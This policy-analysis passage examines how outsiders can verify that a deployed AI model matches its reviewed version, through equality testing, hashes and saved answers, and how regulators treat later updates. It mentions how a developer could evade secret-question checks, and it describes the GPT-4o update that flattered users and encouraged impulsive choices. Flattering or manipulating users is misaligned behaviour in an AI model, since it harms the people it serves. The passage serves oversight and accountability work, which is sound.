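Outsiders can also check, without the developer's help, whether a model still answers as the reviewed version did. A model can give different answers to the same question, so they have to compare many answers.

The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same questions, one from a reference copy of the model and one from the service. For each pair of answers to a question, it counts the positions at which both have the same character. If two answers from the same set tend to match much better than two from different sets, the service is probably running something different. To find out how large a gap chance alone could produce, the researchers repeat the calculation on many pairs of sets that both come from the reference copy.

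In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change, such as lower precision or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time. It could often detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was unrelated to the test questions. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

The researchers then tested nine companies that sold access to Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 of 31 services, and five of the nine companies had at least one:

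| Company | Services flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded the company and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

A flagged service is not necessarily worse. In a coding test, how much a service differed from Meta's weights was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. However, some services differed from those weights as much as a different model would.

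Researchers have since made such tests more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible choices. This method can detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the developer reveals those probabilities. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of what it knows, and tests this approach on 16 commercial services.

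Honest companies also run the same model in slightly different ways, which can trigger false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) was designed to tolerate these differences and met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest services it tested. It could detect a service that answered 10% of requests with another model after a few hundred requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied equality testing to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed measurably from OpenAI's.

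All these methods need a reference to compare the released system with. Reviewers of a closed model cannot run a reference copy after the review, so they should save its answers to a set of test questions while they have access. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer that knew the questions could tune a changed system to answer them as before, so reviewers need to keep the questions secret.

Comparing answers tests the whole system, including its instructions and filters, but only on the questions asked. If reviewers sent only harmless questions, they would not notice that the developer had removed a filter for hacking requests. When they find a difference, they cannot tell which part of the system caused it.

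### What each method covers

The last column below lists only the uses that these works report. A developer could use any of the methods internally without announcing it.

| Method | What it proves | What the developer must provide | Are filters and instructions covered? | Reported use with a released frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | What the developer calls the configuration | A label with each answer | Only if the developer changes the label when they change | Yes, OpenAI's fingerprint field |
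| Hash and signature | That a file is identical to the approved one, and who signed it | Access to the file where it runs, for a closed model | Only if hashed separately | None |
| Hardware attestation | That particular software and weights are running in an enclave | Suitable chips, with the model inside the enclave | Yes, if they run inside too | None; Schnabl and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model |
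| Cryptographic proof | That committed weights can produce a given answer, or in sampled versions most of the calculation | Proofs, and a great deal of computation | Instructions in Song's system; not separate filters | None; *Seal, Then Sample* reports one run on an open 70-billion-parameter model |
| Comparing answers | That answers probably do or do not come from the same system | Nothing, beyond access for the reviewers to collect reference answers | Yes, as far as they affect the chosen questions | Yes, by researchers testing resold GPT-5 |

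For a 30-day review, cryptographic proofs still take too much computation, and enclaves would require the developer to rebuild much of its service. Hashes and saved answers are available now, and each makes up for a weakness of the other. A hash detects even the smallest change to a file, but it can't show whether the developer is running that file. Saved answers can reveal that the developer has switched to a different one, though they miss small changes.

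### A release-day check for Larch 2

The check on Larch 2 could begin during the review. While testing the model, the reviewers would hash its weights, instructions and filters on the machines they are using. They would also save ten answers to each of 25 secret questions, some of them close to what the filters block.

On release day, an inspector hashes the same files on a few servers chosen at random. A colleague with an ordinary account sends the questions again. The response then depends on what they find:

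| Hashes | Answers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Similar | The finding applies to the release |
| Differ | Similar or different | The developer has two working days to show that the change is within the limits in the record; if it cannot, the reviewers announce that their finding does not cover the release |
| Match | Different | The reviewers repeat the test with new questions, and if the difference persists, look for a part they did not hash or a server running something else |

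When a test raises an alarm, the reviewers should repeat it before accusing anyone. If they ran the comparison every day for a month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, they would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm would cut that to about 0.3%.

Developers would probably object most to inspectors on their servers, since every visitor is a risk to the weights. A government could instead accept hashes that the developer's own staff compute and sign, with a penalty for false statements. This would catch an engineer's mistake but might miss deliberate deception, and reviewers would have to rely on the saved answers to detect that. Ristea and Mavroudis regard routine maintenance, not deception, as the usual reason a hosted system stops matching its evaluation, so even a self-reported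 hash would be useful.

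## Updates after release

Even if the reviewed model matches the released one, the match lasts only until the developer next changes the product. Most established regulators sort changes by how likely they are to affect safety, and they usually let the company do the first sorting. This avoids requiring a new review for every small bug fix, as would happen if a finding lapsed at the first change. It also avoids keeping a finding in force until somebody proves harm, when it may describe a version that nobody uses.

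### Nuclear plants: eight reasons to ask first

A US nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculated consequences of a list of accidents. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations, lets the operator make some changes to what the report describes without the NRC's prior approval. The operator needs approval if a change alters the licence's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria.

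Four of the criteria cover more than a minimal increase in how often an accident or malfunction happens, or in how much harm it does. Two cover a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new result. One covers the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the last covers a change in the method of calculation. The operator must record why a change meets none of them and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

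The Federal Register (1999) defines an increase in radiation dose as "minimal" if it uses up at most 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit, and the total does not exceed a stricter guideline value for that accident. In one example, a plant calculates a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) after an accident with fuel. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline value is 75. Ten percent of the gap is 27.5 rem, so a change that raises the dose by 40 rem, to 65, needs approval.

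The allowed increase shrinks as the plant nears the limit, but small changes can still add up. The same operator could go from 25 to 52.5 rem with one change and then to 65 with another, without asking for approval either time. It would presumably have to count a single project as one change, but two unrelated projects would each pass. The NRC's advisory committee thought the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification and also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

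The criterion on methods stops an operator from hiding a real increase by switching to a more favourable calculation. In July 2026, the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* to let operators change methods without review if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating their models. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments.

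Section 50.59 depends on operators judging their own changes correctly. Southern California Edison used it to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without prior approval, starting in 2009. In January 2012 a small radiation leak led to the discovery of damage to hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators, according to the broadcaster KPBS. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC later blamed vibration caused by design changes. In June 2013 the company told the NRC that it would not restart either reactor.

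The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether the company should have asked the NRC first. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no assurance" that a 2009 NRC inspection had been right to accept the company's decision. A former regional official called the generators "basically unlicensable", though he was speaking with hindsight, and a full review might have missed the vibration too. But the NRC had done little checking afterwards. Over ten years, its staff documented only two reviews of the plant's updates to its safety report. One topic of the NRC's own review (2015) was how to better ensure compliance with section 50.59.

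### Drugs: three classes of change

For approved drugs, section 314.70 of the FDA's regulations sorts manufacturing and labelling changes by their potential to harm the product:

| Class | Example | When the company can sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A new formula, including a new inactive ingredient | After the FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects; for some changes, as soon as it receives notice |
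| Minor | Removing an ingredient that only adds colour | At once, with a description in the next annual report |

The company proposes which class a change belongs to, but during the 30 days the FDA can require prior approval. If the FDA later rejects a moderate change, it can order the company to stop selling the drug made with that change.

A company can usually strengthen a warning on a drug's label as soon as it notifies the FDA, because waiting for approval would leave patients without the warning. Similarly, a developer should be able to make an AI model's filter stricter before reviewers approve the change. The stricter filter may block some legitimate requests, but reviewers can check for that afterwards.

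### AI-enabled devices: agreeing on changes in advance

Retraining often improves software that learns from data, but a new FDA submission for each retraining would be slow. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the risks. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without a new submission. The ordinary rules apply if it fails or if the company wants to change something outside the plan.

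The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and others without specialist training take heart ultrasound images. In the main study, eight nurses scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough to assess the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes that states the measurements, the acceptance criteria, and the point at which a change could significantly affect safety.

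The law also guards against gradual drift. A company that claims a new device is equivalent to one already on sale must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version the maker has since changed under its plan.

Such a plan is harder to write for a language model. Caption Guidance does one task, and cardiologists can judge how well a new version does it. A developer could specify in advance how it will test a language model's refusals or its hacking ability, but nobody can list every behaviour that further training might affect. A plan for a language model would therefore work better for changes to filters and system instructions than for changes to weights.

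### Cryptographic software: certified or patched

Certificates for cryptographic software allow much less change. US agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules validated under a joint US and Canadian government programme. Each certificate names particular versions. If the vendor repairs a security flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version, so an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one that has not been validated.

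In December 2013 the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, announced a bug in its validated module that made one method of generating random numbers unusable. The module had passed its validation tests despite the bug. The project decided not to repair it, because changing a validated module takes considerable money and effort. The bug did little harm, since many experts already suspected that the method contained a back door. But repairing a flaw that exposed secret keys would have faced the same obstacle.

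The programme later added a shorter route for fixing publicly known vulnerabilities, in which a laboratory tests mainly the change. In 2025, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services also adopted a policy that gives providers some freedom to run patched versions before they are validated. A rule that froze an AI model's safety filters would have the same problem.

### GPT-5.6 in July and August

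OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026. On 6 August the company put new versions of two models, Sol and Luna, into ChatGPT but kept the old ones in ChatGPT Work and its coding software, Codex. A customer could therefore use one version of Sol in ChatGPT and the other in Codex on the same day, both called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes them by month.

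OpenAI repeated many of its own tests on Sol, but not all:

| Area | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | August version, at the lowest reasoning effort | Similar to the model it replaced in ChatGPT, but worse on gore and sexual content |
| Biology, for the "High" risk level | August version, at maximum effort | Above the warning level on 3 of 4 tests |
| Biology, for the "Critical" level | August version, on 2 of 3 tests | Well below both warning levels, and slightly below the July scores |
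| Hacking | A near-final checkpoint | High but not Critical, like the July version |
| Improving AI systems | Nothing new | OpenAI relied on similar scores in several general tests |

OpenAI skipped the third Critical-level biology test because it decides by a majority of the three tests, and the other two results had already determined the outcome. But the July version had scored 0.529 on the skipped test, against a warning level of 0.600, which was much closer than on the other two tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the update crossed that level.

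OpenAI states that it added no training meant to improve hacking abilities between the tested checkpoint and the release, though training for another purpose can also improve them. It also says the August versions' hacking abilities are similar to those of the July versions, but its table of simulated network attacks has no column for July, so readers cannot check this there.

Sol did worse than the model it replaced on one test, a set of long simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI designed to be difficult. In these, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke the company's rules, compared with 3.3% for the earlier model, a difference OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no rise in bad responses when it tested the model with real users. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

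The card has no section on outside testing of the August versions. METR's June evaluation and UK AISI's jailbreaks involved earlier versions, so anyone who cites them as evidence about today's ChatGPT assumes that the update made no important difference.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI had earlier relied on favourable results from real users and regretted it. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

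OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

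The company then changed its release checks:

- It would treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even without a clear numerical result.
- It would give more weight to people who talk to the model at length before release.
- It would add an optional early phase in which some users try the model and give feedback.
- It would build tests for flattery into its process.
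- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

These are promises about the company's internal process, so outsiders can verify only some of them. The August 2026 card fits the last promise, because it reports the worse result on self-harm along with the improvements. Unlike a drug company, OpenAI could put the old version back within a day, which limits how long a bad update does damage if somebody notices it.

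### When an updated model needs a new report

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a released model is "substantially modified", but it doesn't define that phrase. Instead, large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Two companies that follow their own frameworks could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

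Under the EU Code of Practice, a company must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computation for each answer and serious incidents. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the update. For its most capable models, it must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

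Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic reports on the risks of its models roughly every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model affects the analysis. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the August card links to, covers any update that could plausibly reach a risk level existing safeguards reports do not address. It also covers small updates that prove unexpectedly capable and new features that make the old reports inapplicable.

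Suppose the developer of Larch 2, an invented model, updates it four months after release and keeps the name. The developer has trained the model further on programming, and the model's success rate in a simulated network attack has risen from 30% to 40%. The developer has also added a browser that lets the model act in users' online accounts, but has not changed the filters.

| Test | What decides | New report for Larch 2? |
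|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's own published meaning of "substantially modified" | Depends on the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the change materially undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks | Probably, and before release |
| Anthropic's policy | Whether the model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | Probably not until the next regular report |
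| OpenAI's framework | Whether existing reports on capabilities and safeguards still cover the model | Probably not for the training; perhaps for the browser |
| The sample record for Larch 2 | Whether a fixed part changed, or another part went beyond its limits | Yes, because the weights changed and the browser is new |

The tests give different results mainly because they compare the update with different things. The EU code compares it with what the developer argued about the same model. Anthropic's policy compares it with the strongest models the company has already analysed, so an update to a weaker model would rarely matter. That is sensible for estimating the worst a company's models can do, but it gives customers of the weaker model little information. Under OpenAI's framework, a model already treated as High could improve a lot without needing a new safeguards report.

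The update might instead only make Larch 2 flatter its users, as an update to GPT-4o did before OpenAI withdrew it. That would probably not trigger OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests, because the model's dangerous abilities would be unchanged. It might trigger the EU code, which counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks, but the developer would first have to notice the flattery. Tests based on capability could easily miss this kind of fault.

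### The cost of reviewing every update

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026. The June 24 update came 43 days before the August one. If every change needed a 30-day review, outside testers such as CAISI and UK AISI would have spent 30 of those 43 days on one OpenAI product. They would have had less time for new models, in which a large jump in dangerous abilities is more likely. The reviews would also have delayed improvements such as the August version of Sol, which the company says made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's difficult test questions.

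But if nobody reviews small updates, they can add up to a large change. OpenAI's card gives scores for five successive models in ChatGPT on a test that combines images with requests for hateful content:

| Model | Share of responses that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.4% |

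OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant on its image tests, but the rate on this test rose at every step and ended at seven times its starting level. The card does not give the number of questions, so chance may explain some of the rise. The last model is also new rather than an update. Other results improved over the same period, with the share of bad responses on images related to self-harm falling from 12.9% to 7.7%. The models were not getting steadily less safe overall, but a company that compares each version only with the one before could miss a rise like the one on this test.

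Suppose reviewers find that a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and they let each update be up to one percentage point worse than the previous version. After 12 monthly updates, the rate could be 14%. If they instead applied the nuclear rule with a limit of 5%, each update could use up at most a tenth of the gap between the current rate and the limit, and the rate after a year would be at most about 4.2%. But the first update could add only 0.3 points. Reviewers would need about 27,000 requests per version to check a margin that small, by the same calculation used to compare checkpoints during a review.

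Comparing every update with the version that reviewers examined, as the device law does, and allowing one point in total would take fewer requests, about 2,400 per version. The developer could not knowingly let 12 updates together use up more than that point. It would have to keep the reviewed version available and use the same questions and grading each time, because a change in the test could hide a change in the model. The nuclear rule restricts changes of method for this reason.

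This works for short requests, but not for simulated attacks, where even a ten-point margin takes hundreds of expensive attempts. For these, a full review at fixed intervals is more practical. Six months, as in the EU code, seems reasonable if large changes in training or tools also trigger a review. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a comparable rule that required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, even if no single update was large.

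Developers should be able to skip the wait in two cases. They should need no approval to return to a version that reviewers have already examined. If approval had been required, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the overly flattering version of GPT-4o in a day. Developers should also be able to release an urgent security fix at once, as long as they report it to the reviewers within a few days and the reviewers test it afterwards. Because a developer could label an ordinary update urgent to avoid a review, the security exception should cover only changes that block more requests or remove access, and reviewers should be able to order the developer to restore the earlier version.
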